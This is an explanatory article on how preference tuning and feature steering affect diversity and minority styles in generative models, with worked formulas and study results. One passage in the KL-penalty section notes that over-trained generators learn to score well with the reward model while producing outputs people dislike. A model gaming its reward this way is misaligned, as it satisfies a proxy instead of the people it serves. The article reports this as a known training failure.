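# Feature Steering versus Preference Tuning for Diverse Images, Music and Text

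## How preference tuning and feature steering work

A generative model produces images, music or text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of existing works, which teaches it to imitate both good and bad ones. They rarely want to release the model in this state, so they shape its output further. Preference tuning trains the model more, until it produces outputs that people, or a model that predicts their judgments, prefer. Feature steering adjusts quantities inside the model during generation, without retraining it. These quantities correspond to recognizable properties, such as the texture of watercolor or the sound of a harpsichord.

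For creative work, the choice between preference tuning and feature steering matters for three questions: whether outputs become more alike, whether minority aesthetic and cultural styles survive, and who decides which values shape the result. No known experiment runs both methods on the same creative model and measures diversity the same way for each. The answers therefore have to come from studies of one method at a time, and they depend heavily on what each study compared.

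### Paired choices and the reward model

A base model is the generator before any instruction training or preference tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares one with a model that had both. Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by unrelated text about governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, the tuned model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

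Instruction training teaches a model the question-and-answer format by having it imitate example answers. Preference tuning usually comes afterward and uses comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. This is plausible, since most people can say which of two songs they prefer even though few could write the one they chose.

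The choices then train a reward model, a network that gives any output a single score. For text it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The predicted chance that A wins is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A leads by one point, and 95 percent if A leads by three. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the reward model orders correctly by one point, and 1.31 for a pair that it orders incorrectly by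 one point.

The formula has no term for who made the choice, so each output gets one score even when the dataset combines choices from people with opposite tastes. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this treats human variation as noise around an average preference, when the variation is itself information.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

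Once the reward model is trained, the generator produces outputs for a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The whole procedure, including the comparisons, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the reward model only approximates what people like, enough training will lead the generator to produce outputs that score well even though people wouldn't like them. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms.

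The usual restraint is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. Write p for the generator in training and q for a frozen earlier copy, the reference model, which is most often the instruction-trained version. Training then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ q)

where KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p(y) / q(y)) over the outputs y that p produces, and β is the weight of the penalty.

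For example, an image generator might produce a watercolor for the prompt "a garden" one time in five and a photograph otherwise. If tuning swaps those shares, the KL term is 0.83. The swap raises the tuning objective if watercolors score more than about 0.14 points higher than photographs with β at 0.1, or more than about 1.4 points higher with β at 1.

Because the average runs over what the tuned model produces, the penalty is lopsided. Suppose 5 percent of the reference model's images are in some rare style, and the tuned model stops producing that style altogether while keeping everything else in proportion. The KL term is then only 0.05. Lambert gives the reason: outputs to which the tuned model assigns almost no probability contribute almost nothing to the sum. So the penalty guards strongly against outputs that were very unlikely before tuning, and weakly against the disappearance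 of a rare style. (It would be wrong to conclude that reinforcement learning wipes out whatever it does not reward. Lambert also reports experiments in which it cost language models fewer of their existing skills than training by imitation did.)

Training with the penalty still preserves diversity much better than training without it. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is partly meant to preserve diversity, since without it a generator can collapse onto a single high-reward answer. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) shows the penalty's effect with an image generator and PickScore, a reward model for pictures. The penalty prevented the loss of image diversity that occurred without it, and lowered the PickScore result only slightly, from 23.41 to 23.31.

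### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: for any reward, the generator that best satisfies the penalized objective has an explicit formula. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the two generators. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, r(y) equals β log(p(y) / q(y)). Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the generator itself:

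−log σ( β log(p(chosen) / q(chosen)) − β log(p(rejected) / q(rejected)) )

Before training, p equals q, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Training then raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, making the largest corrections on pairs that the generator currently ranks most wrongly. The weight β still restrains training, and *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of filling in missing parts of images, explains that a large value dampens the learning of preferences.

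DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute to run, which accounts for much of its popularity. It still relies on the same kind of paired choices and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it doesn't address concerns about whose choices went into the data.

### From text to images and music

Most current image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and remove it over a number of steps until a picture remains. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives the same objective as for text, reward minus β times KL, with a picture in place of a written answer. In the most common arrangement, according to *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026), an outside reward model scores the finished picture and training increases that score.

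The model makes an image in many steps but gets a score only at the end. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to treat each denoising step as a choice and credit the whole chain of choices with the final image's reward. Flow-matching models are ordinarily deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so researchers have to add randomness to the steps to give the model different options. DPO also has a version for images called Diffusion-DPO, the foundational method in the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024). It uses pairs of preferred and dispreferred images to adjust how the model removes noise at each step.

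Music models come in both kinds. MusicLM generates a recording as a sequence of small units, much as a language model generates words, so RLHF applies to it almost unchanged. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) describes how MusicRL did this with about 300,000 paired choices from users. One version was trained on rewards for audio quality and fit with the written description, another was trained on the users' choices, and human listeners preferred the version that combined both. Audio quality and fit with the text explained only part of listeners' preferences. Much of the rest is presumably taste, but the dataset is private, so outsiders cannot check whose taste it records.

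DiffRhythm+, a diffusion model for full-length songs, uses DPO instead. Its criteria include scores from Audiobox-aesthetic, a model that predicts human aesthetic ratings. Such a system learns from listeners indirectly, and its tuning can be no more varied than the songs Audiobox-aesthetic scores highly.

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Feature steering starts from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text or patch of an image. A model represents far more concepts than it has numbers per layer, so each number takes part in many concepts and seldom means anything on its own. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of these numbers that rise and fall with one recognizable property, and they call each such direction a feature.

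A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard form. For an activation x, the encoder computes a much longer list z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

z = f(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

The function f sets small values to zero. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where the first term measures the reconstruction error, the second counts the nonzero entries of z, and λ sets the weight of that count. The autoencoder must therefore describe each activation with a few entries from a large dictionary, which tends to make each entry stand for one thing. Each row of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used on the language model Gemma 2 had dictionaries of about 131,000 features, of which 10 or 11 were active at a time.

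The same method works on image generators. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model. They enforced sparsity more directly, by keeping only the k largest entries of z and discarding the rest. In one set-up, k was 64 and the dictionary held 64,000 features. At first, more than 99 percent of the features were dead, meaning almost never active. Rescaling the activations brought that share below 30 percent.

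This procedure does not label the features. To label one, researchers collect the examples that activate it most strongly and identify what they have in common, now usually with a language model. Shabalin and colleagues showed a model images with the active areas painted blue, had it write a shared explanation, and then had it judge whether individual images fitted that explanation. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a similar check for text, in which a second language model predicts from the label where the feature will be active.

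These labels are best treated as hypotheses. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found two features that made a model write in lowercase more than 90 percent of the time, although their labels were about things like audio and punctuation. Jørgensen and Hansen got better steering when they dropped machine-written labels and matched features with the tags people put on their own forum posts.

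Jørgensen and Hansen expect the feature dictionary to favor frequent topics, because a feature that helps reconstruct many examples lowers the reconstruction error more than one that helps with only a few. If they are right, a rare musical or visual tradition may have no feature of its own. Steering could then underrepresent minority traditions because they are rare in the data, even though it has no raters to outvote a minority.

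### Steering, steering vectors and sliders

Once a feature has a direction d, steering is an addition:

x' = x + αd

The user or developer chooses the strength α. Positive values strengthen the property and negative values weaken it. The rest of the model then runs on x' instead of x. The weights never change, so setting α back to zero restores the original model. Jørgensen and Hansen use a variant that sets the feature to a fixed level, whatever its level was before, and adds back the part of x that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

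Researchers can also choose where and when to steer an image generator. Shabalin and colleagues added a feature to selected areas of the picture and for only five of seven denoising steps, because steering throughout produced visible artifacts. Steering can also fail to have any effect. For example, their anime-style feature changed "A cartoon" but not "A person".

A steering vector replaces d in the same formula but is computed differently. Xie's version takes pairs of prompts, one with an instruction or worked example and one without, records the activations for both, and averages the differences. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) names ActAdd and CAA as well-known methods that also build vectors from contrasting activations. Building a steering vector doesn't require an autoencoder, and a few dozen good pairs may be enough. But the vector contains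 everything that differs between the two sets. If all the sad songs in a set of examples are slow, the "sad" vector will also slow the music down, and inspecting the vector won't reveal this.

Sliders, which are popular with image generators, combine elements of steering and tuning. A slider is a small adapter, a set of extra weights that a developer trains to change one visual property, such as the age of a face or the amount of detail. During generation, the model adds s times the adapter's weights to its original weights, and the user sets s. Unlike feature steering, a slider requires training and changes the weights in use, but it lets the user choose the direction and amount of the change, which preference tuning does not.

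The methods also differ in when people choose which property to control. For a slider or a steering vector, they must choose it beforehand and supply examples or a training signal for it, while a sparse autoencoder first produces a dictionary of features that people choose from afterwards.

### What "diverse" can mean

Within-prompt diversity is how much the outputs differ when someone repeats the same request. In the Stanford lecture *Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen (2025) gave an example of low within-prompt diversity. When asked for a random number, preference-tuned models pick 7 almost every time, because 7 seemed the most random answer to the people who rated their answers.

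Breadth is the number of different styles or contents a model can produce when a user explicitly asks for each one. An image generator that can make a woodblock print, an Orthodox icon and a Madhubani painting on request has breadth, even if the prompt "a picture of a fish" always produces the same glossy photograph.

Homogenization is a loss of within-prompt diversity, a loss of breadth, or a growing similarity across the works of many users. Individual users can easily miss the third kind. For example, forty students may each get a decent story from the same assistant and discover only when the class anthology comes out that nine of the stories are about lighthouse keepers.

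A model's output is pluralistic if, taken together, it covers many tastes and traditions, or if users can direct it to any one of them. Herremans and Roy note that "upbeat workout music" could reasonably mean retro guitar solos, techno pop or an orchestra. A pluralistic music model would produce a range of these or whichever one the listener named.

Sorensen's lecture uses haiku about sharks to show that more variety is not always better. A model that always returns the same good haiku gives a valid answer with no diversity, while one that picks words at random is as diverse as possible but doesn't write haiku. A diversity score therefore means little without some measure of whether the outputs still answer the request.

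### Three senses of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a language model to be pluralistic, and they expect the definitions to extend to images and audio. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one response. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.) A model is steerably pluralistic if its response faithfully reflects a perspective or attribute it is given. It is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as some reference population would. For the prompt "a wedding", an Overton-pluralistic model would produce a set of pictures that spans many traditions, a steerably pluralistic model would correctly depict a Yoruba wedding for a user who asks for one, and a distributionally pluralistic model would show each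 kind of wedding as often as it occurs in some population.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that each sense needs its own evidence. Evidence for the steerable sense must show that the output fits the condition, not only that it changes when the condition does. Sorensen and colleagues warn that overly broad attributes can reduce a group to a stereotype. A slider marked "African" would be an obvious example.

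Preference tuning can promote diversity in the Overton sense to the extent that raters like answers with several perspectives, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train for it directly. This works better for essays than for pictures or songs, which have less room for several answers at once. In the lecture, Sorensen gives a mixed verdict on the steerable sense, because the first round of training supplies the range of perspectives, while later training makes the model better at following instructions to adopt one.

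Standard preference tuning does worst in the distributional sense. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' survey answers with people's, using a distance on which zero means identical distributions. For Gemma 7B and respondents in the United States, the distance rose from 0.36 before tuning to 0.52 after, and for Japan from 0.33 to 0.51. It also rose for nearly all the other models they tested. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the team could not be sure that one version had been tuned from the other. These results come from multiple-choice answers, so they are at most suggestive for stories or pictures. Further training can also bring models closer to human distributions. Sorensen's lecture also presents Spectrum Tuning, which does this by training models to imitate data that contains human variation.

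Feature steering fits the steerable sense most naturally, provided the dictionary has the right feature and the result is faithful. In principle it could also serve the other two senses. Someone could generate one picture for each of twenty style features, or draw features at random in chosen proportions. But they would have to choose the styles or proportions, and Sorensen and colleagues admit that it is unclear which population a general-purpose model should match. Matching a population also means that a tradition followed by 1 percent of people gets 1 percent of the output, which its members may not regard as survival.

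### Prompting as the baseline

The baseline for both methods is plain prompting, which takes less work. If adding "in the style of an ink-wash scroll" to the prompt already produces a good ink-wash scroll, neither retraining the model nor changing its activations has added any breadth.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models toward a given concept, rates outputs for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. In its original results, simple prompts beat sparse autoencoders by a wide margin. Jørgensen and Hansen, who set out to defend autoencoders, brought them close to trained adapters by choosing and labeling features better, but prompting still scored higher. They note that the comparison can seem unfair, since the model's developers trained it to follow prompts.

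Prompting has limits of its own that matter for minority styles. A user has to know that a style exists and what it is called, and the model has to connect that name with the right look or sound. Most requests don't name a style, so the output depends on the model's defaults, which preference tuning changes for all users at once.

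## Why preference tuning gives majority taste more than its share

Preference tuning can make a model produce the majority's favorite far more often than the share of raters who prefer it. Suppose an image generator can answer the prompt "a garden" with a watercolor or a photograph, and 60 percent of raters prefer the watercolor. With the KL weights that developers commonly use, a generator that fully optimized the training objective would produce watercolors at least 98 percent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result for both RLHF and DPO.

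### The calculation for two outputs

For any generator p and reference model q, the tuning objective, average reward minus β · KL(p ‖ q), equals

β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*), where p*(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in p* add up to one. Z doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when p equals p*. The best generator therefore multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this same formula, which is why the result covers both methods.

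The rewards come from the raters. Let m be the share of raters who prefer output A to output B. Bradley–Terry training fits their choices best when the predicted chance that A wins equals m:

σ(r(A) − r(B)) = m, so r(A) − r(B) = log(m / (1 − m))

Dividing p*(A) by p*(B) cancels Z and leaves

p*(A) / p*(B) = (q(A) / q(B)) · (m / (1 − m))^(1/β)

So the tuned odds are the starting odds times the raters' odds to the power 1/β. A 60 percent majority has odds of 1.5. If the starting odds are equal and β is 1, the tuned odds are also 1.5, and A gets 60 percent of the output. If β is 0.1, they are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and A gets 98 percent. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. With equal starting odds, A's share of the output is:

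| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A taste can dominate the output without belonging to a majority. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to many outputs, if a single set of scores can describe all the choices. Tuning then multiplies each output's starting probability by the share of people who like it best, raised to the power 1/β. Suppose four styles are the favorites of 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent of people, and the reference model produces them equally often. At β = 0.1, the most popular style gets about 75 percent of the output and the least popular about 1 percent.

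The starting odds can offset this. In the garden example at β = 0.1, the two styles would end up equal if the reference model produced 58 photographs for every watercolor. A rare style can gain from preference tuning if enough raters prefer it. A style that is rare in the training data and a minority taste starts with low odds, and tuning lowers them further.

### When the result applies

The calculation assumes that a single reward is trained on everyone's choices and that raters disagree about the same prompt. If a prompt asks for an ink-wash scroll, most raters will presumably prefer a picture that looks like one, whatever their own taste. The result therefore applies mainly to within-prompt diversity on open requests, and it doesn't by itself predict a loss of breadth.

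Another assumption is that training reaches p*. Real training usually stops earlier, and a reward model estimates the raters' split from pairs that only a few people have judged. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 may restrain the model much less in one project than in another.

Exaggerating the majority can be useful when the minority is wrong. Raters disagree 37 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices between chatbot responses, and Slocum and colleagues, who used it, note that much of this may be random error. A low β then works somewhat like a majority vote, which cancels out individual mistakes. In pictures and music, more of the disagreement is probably real taste, but the formula treats both kinds alike. Raising β to 1 is therefore not an easy fix, because it would preserve mistakes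 along with minority tastes. With equal starting odds, if 10 percent of raters carelessly chose a six-fingered hand over a normal one, six-fingered hands would make up 10 percent of the output.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, while *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse. These results are compatible because the proof shows only that the best generator gives some probability to every output the reference model can produce. For a 20 percent minority at β = 0.1, that probability is about one in a million, so hardly any user would see the output. Blaming the penalty itself also seems misleading, since weakening it makes the imbalance worse. The imbalance arises because the penalty is weak relative to the reward and because one weight controls two different things.

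### Soft Preference Learning

The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

KL(p ‖ q) = C(p, q) − H(p)

H(p) is the entropy, which is high when the generator spreads its output widely. C(p, q) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the generator produces things that are improbable under the reference model. Ordinary preference tuning gives both the weight β. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which gives entropy a weight of its own, written η here:

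average reward + η · H(p) − β · C(p, q)

The best odds then become

(q(A) / q(B))^(β/η) · (m / (1 − m))^(1/η)

Setting η equal to β gives ordinary preference tuning. If η is 1 instead and the starting odds are equal, a 60 percent majority gets 60 percent of the output. Unequal starting odds also matter much less when η is 1. With β at 0.1, starting odds of 10 to 1 shrink to about 1.3 to 1. This boosts styles the reference model rarely produces, but it equally boosts gibberish, which the reference model also rarely produces.

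The ratio η/β works like a temperature for whole outputs. Ordinary temperature, the usual control for randomness in a language model, flattens the probabilities for each word or word fragment separately, and one bad choice can ruin the rest of the output. SPL flattens the probabilities of complete responses while preserving their ranking.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on HH-RLHF with DPO and with SPL. They held β at 0.1 and raised η/β from 1 to 11. They paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures, and measured diversity on 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling in all nine pairs. In six, it also beat DPO with sampling rules that discard improbable words.

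The sample stories about a doctor and a relative show the difference. Both DPO stories are about a Dr. Amelia and her sick father. At a temperature of 1.4, one DPO story breaks down into fragments of computer code. With η/β at 2, SPL's two stories are readable and have different doctors and relatives, although a character called Brenden appears in one without explanation.

Quality still fell as η rose, and the best results came from settings between plain DPO and η = 1, the setting that in theory gives each taste its proportional share. The tests measured how much responses varied, but not whether the variation matched the split among raters. SPL's advantage was clearest when a model could try many times. On the hardest grade-school math problems, the SPL model found a correct answer within 128 attempts 58.3 percent of the time, compared with 48.8 percent for plain DPO. Plain DPO was generally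 better on easier problems.

### A training target with one peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and work out what perfect training would produce. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output by more than 10^43. They conclude that a generator that collapses onto one kind of output has often done what its objective specifies, in which case more computing power or better optimization won't help.

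The title of their paper is stronger than the result, because the same formula allows several peaks if β is large enough relative to the differences in reward. But they also show that if two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities in p* is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A reward model that rates a rare style as highly as a common one therefore leaves the rare style just as rare relative to the common one.

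GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start. The formula predicts that equally rewarded answers will keep their starting ratio, so the target alone can't explain the collapse.

The repair raises the rewards of rare outputs that score above a quality threshold, until all outputs above the threshold are equally likely in the target distribution. Many runs of the number test then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. Results on open-ended creative questions were less clear. The repaired versions gave an average of 4.1 or 4.6 distinct answers, depending on the form of the KL penalty, compared with 3.9 for the closest ordinary method and 4.0 before tuning. But every tuned version was less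 diverse than the untuned model on a measure based on similarity of meaning. The repair would also do little for a style that most raters dislike, because the style's score would stay below the threshold.

Others see more promise in changing the penalty itself. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have largely overlooked alternatives to the usual KL divergence for stopping tuned models from doing worse over repeated attempts. They study problems with checkable answers, so their work doesn't directly address conflicts of taste. GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not reliably preserve several peaks.

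### Why frequent outputs pull ahead

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers a possible explanation for results like the number test. Reinforcement learning updates a generator on its own samples, so outputs that appear more often get more updates. Suppose a model answers "1" in 60 percent of its attempts, "2" in 30 percent, and gives an invalid answer in the rest. Both valid answers earn more than the average reward, but "1" gets twice as much reinforcement, so its lead grows and it makes up an even larger share of the next round's samples.

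Their proof covers training on average reward alone. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward its starting value, so the result should depend on the strength of the penalty and the length of training. Sinha and colleagues think such penalties reduce the collapse but don't remove its cause.

One proposed method, inverse probability scaling, divides each output's reward by how often that output appears in the current batch. The reward is doubled for an output that makes up half the batch and multiplied by sixteen for one that makes up a sixteenth. Training then stabilizes when each output's probability is proportional to its reward. On HypoSpace, a benchmark in which language models must give many different explanations of the same data, the method recovered between 44 and 90 percent of the valid answers, depending on the task, compared with between 10 and 32 percent for the ordinary version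 of the algorithm.

Sinha and colleagues did not test a creative task, and their method would be hard to apply to one. It needs outputs that a program can count, but two stories are almost never identical. In a batch of sixteen different stories, each appears once, so the scaling changes nothing. Someone would first have to sort the stories into kinds, and that person would decide which differences count as diversity.

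Bradley–Terry scores also have no natural zero, so "proportional to reward" has no fixed meaning for them. Scores of 1 and 2 would give shares of 33 and 67 percent, but adding ten to both scores would change the shares to 48 and 52 percent. Using exp(r) as the reward would avoid this problem, and for two outputs it would reproduce the raters' split.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

Even raters with identical tastes could narrow a model's output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the loss of diversity to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text regardless of its merit. They cite psychological research that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily processed text as better. To model this, they split the reward into true usefulness and a bonus for text that is probable under the base model:

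r(y) = u(y) + τ log q(y)

Here u is the true usefulness and τ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best generator gives

p*(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + τ/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

If τ is positive, the exponent on q is greater than 1, so common outputs become more common and rare ones rarer. This matters most when many outputs are equally useful, as with jokes or poems, because typicality then determines which of them the model favors.

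To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable each response was under two large base models. The estimates of τ were 0.57 and 0.65, with standard errors of about 0.07. These estimates can't be used directly in the exponent above, because the team averaged log-probability over each response's length. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had at least 1.42 times the odds of a higher helpfulness rating. At β = 0.1, ideal preference tuning would raise that factor to the tenth power, or about 33.

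Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Clear writing may be both more helpful and more probable, in which case some of the measured bias is a sound judgment of quality. The team also checked four other preference datasets, where the chosen response was the more probable one in 54 to 62 percent of pairs. That evidence is weaker because it doesn't control for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 made the choices instead of people. All the evidence here concerns text. Also, output that is typical for a base model may not be familiar to a particular rater. A listener who grew up with Carnatic music may find it more familiar than the pop songs that dominate a training set.

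Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. This helps because the most typical answer is then a varied set of jokes rather than a single stereotyped one. When asked repeatedly for a story that begins "Without a goodbye," one model kept writing about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her side of the bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapsed during a set.

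The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, by an automatic measure. Human judges also saw more variety. They rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average rose from 1.83 to 3.01. Asking for five jokes without probabilities raised it to 2.93, so most of the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities added more for poems and stories. The method uses more computation per request, and weaker models sometimes wrote worse with it.

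Verbalized sampling also shows that tuning had not erased the missing variety. Zhang and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on poems at each stage of its training. The base model scored 45 percent for diversity. With direct requests, the score fell to 21 percent after instruction training and 11 percent after DPO, but verbalized sampling kept it at around 30 percent through the later stages. Instruction training therefore caused more of the loss than preference tuning did. This pattern isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more diverse than the data they should match, and that further training by imitation can correct either too much or too little diversity.

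Recovering the base model's range only partly helps minority styles. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name US states, its stated probabilities resembled those of its training data. If the same is true of styles, a tradition that is rare on the web remains rare in the model's output. Users can also ask only for low-probability responses, which increased diversity in the team's tests.

### Rewards that depend on the user

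The majority effect depends on a single reward for everyone. If the reward also depends on a user or group g, the best generator becomes

p*(y | g) ∝ q(y) · exp(r(y, g)/β)

In the garden example, the generator could then give watercolors to the people who prefer them and photographs to the rest. If everyone made the same number of requests, about 60 percent of the images would be watercolors, even at a low β. Images would still vary across users, although each person might see very little variety.

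Training a separate reward for each group of raters leaves the same problem within each group. If 60 percent of the raters in a group prefer one style, a reward trained on the group's pooled choices exaggerates that preference. A personal reward model avoids this, but it needs information about each person's preferences.

The condition can be a number instead of a description of a person. *Forty Shades of Blue* presents MODA, a method that trains one language model to respond to numbered modes, so that different numbers lead to different kinds of high-quality output. A user can get variety by changing the number, without revealing anything about themselves. But the numbers are abstract labels, so someone looking for a particular tradition may have to try them one by one.

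## Fiction from one language model before and after preference tuning

Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers rated AI-assisted stories more highly than stories written without AI, but the AI-assisted stories resembled one another more. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojić and colleagues, 2025) found similar repetition when GPT-4 wrote alone. When GPT-4 continued Franz Kafka's short story "Give It Up" 100 times, the continuations shared repeated words, such as "bakery", and larger story elements that counting words would not detect.

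Neither experiment could show which stage of training was responsible, because developers rarely release the intermediate versions of a model. The Allen Institute for AI does release them for its OLMo models, and *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of one with 32 billion parameters. The first is the base model. The second adds instruction training, also called supervised fine-tuning, and the third adds DPO, the preference tuning stage. The fourth adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

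### Continuing human stories

Li and colleagues used 3,023 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019, 230 stories that 28 recruited writers produced in workshops, and 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story after 40, 60, 80 and 90 percent of its sentences and had each version of OLMo write five continuations from each cut. They compared these continuations with the original human-written ending.

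The first was how unevenly a story moves between topics. A separate model turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the distance between the lists for neighboring sentences was the size of the topic jump. Unevenness is the standard deviation of these jumps divided by their mean. It was 0.117 / 1.133, or about 0.10, for the *New Yorker* endings and 0.095 / 1.167, or about 0.08, for the final version of OLMo. OLMo's average jump was slightly larger than the human one, but its jumps varied less in size.

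In one human story, a snorkeler floats on gentle waves and wishes the moment would last. Then the boat's bell clangs for lunch, and the story ends with a reflection on the trip. The final OLMo continued the same opening with a single scene of rising suspense about a shadow on the sand. The human version scored 0.42 for unevenness and OLMo's scored 0.11. This measure depends on the order of the sentences. Shuffling them lowered the average score by 0.023 for the *New Yorker* endings but by only 0.005 for the final model's continuations.

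The second measure was the share of sentences with high-intensity emotion, meaning either conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust) or surprise and curiosity. The classifier that labeled the sentences matched the reference labels on only 66 percent of test sentences, but a simulation suggested that errors of this kind make the gap between human and model text look smaller than it is.

The third measure was the spread of styles. Another model represented each sentence's style, as far as possible independently of its content, and the team calculated how much the average style varied between continuations. Simple features such as comma rates and word lengths also varied less in the final model's writing than in the human endings, although the difference was smaller.

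### Results at each stage

These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| | Human | Base | Instruction training | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Loss of unevenness relative to human | – | 8.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| High-intensity sentences | 41% | 79% | 37% | 22% | 21% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
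| Style variance across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Style variance among five continuations of one opening (base = 1) | – | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The base model's fiction also differed from the human authors'. It was far more emotional, and its style varied six times as much. Instruction training brought emotion and style variance close to the human level, DPO then took both well below it, and RLVR changed little.

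Li and colleagues conclude that the final model was farther from human levels of emotion than the base model. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, where the difference is about one percentage point. For high-intensity sentences, the final model was closer, at 20 points below the human level compared with 38 points above it for the base model. The loss of emotion was also selective, with sadness staying slightly above the human level and warmth slightly below it.

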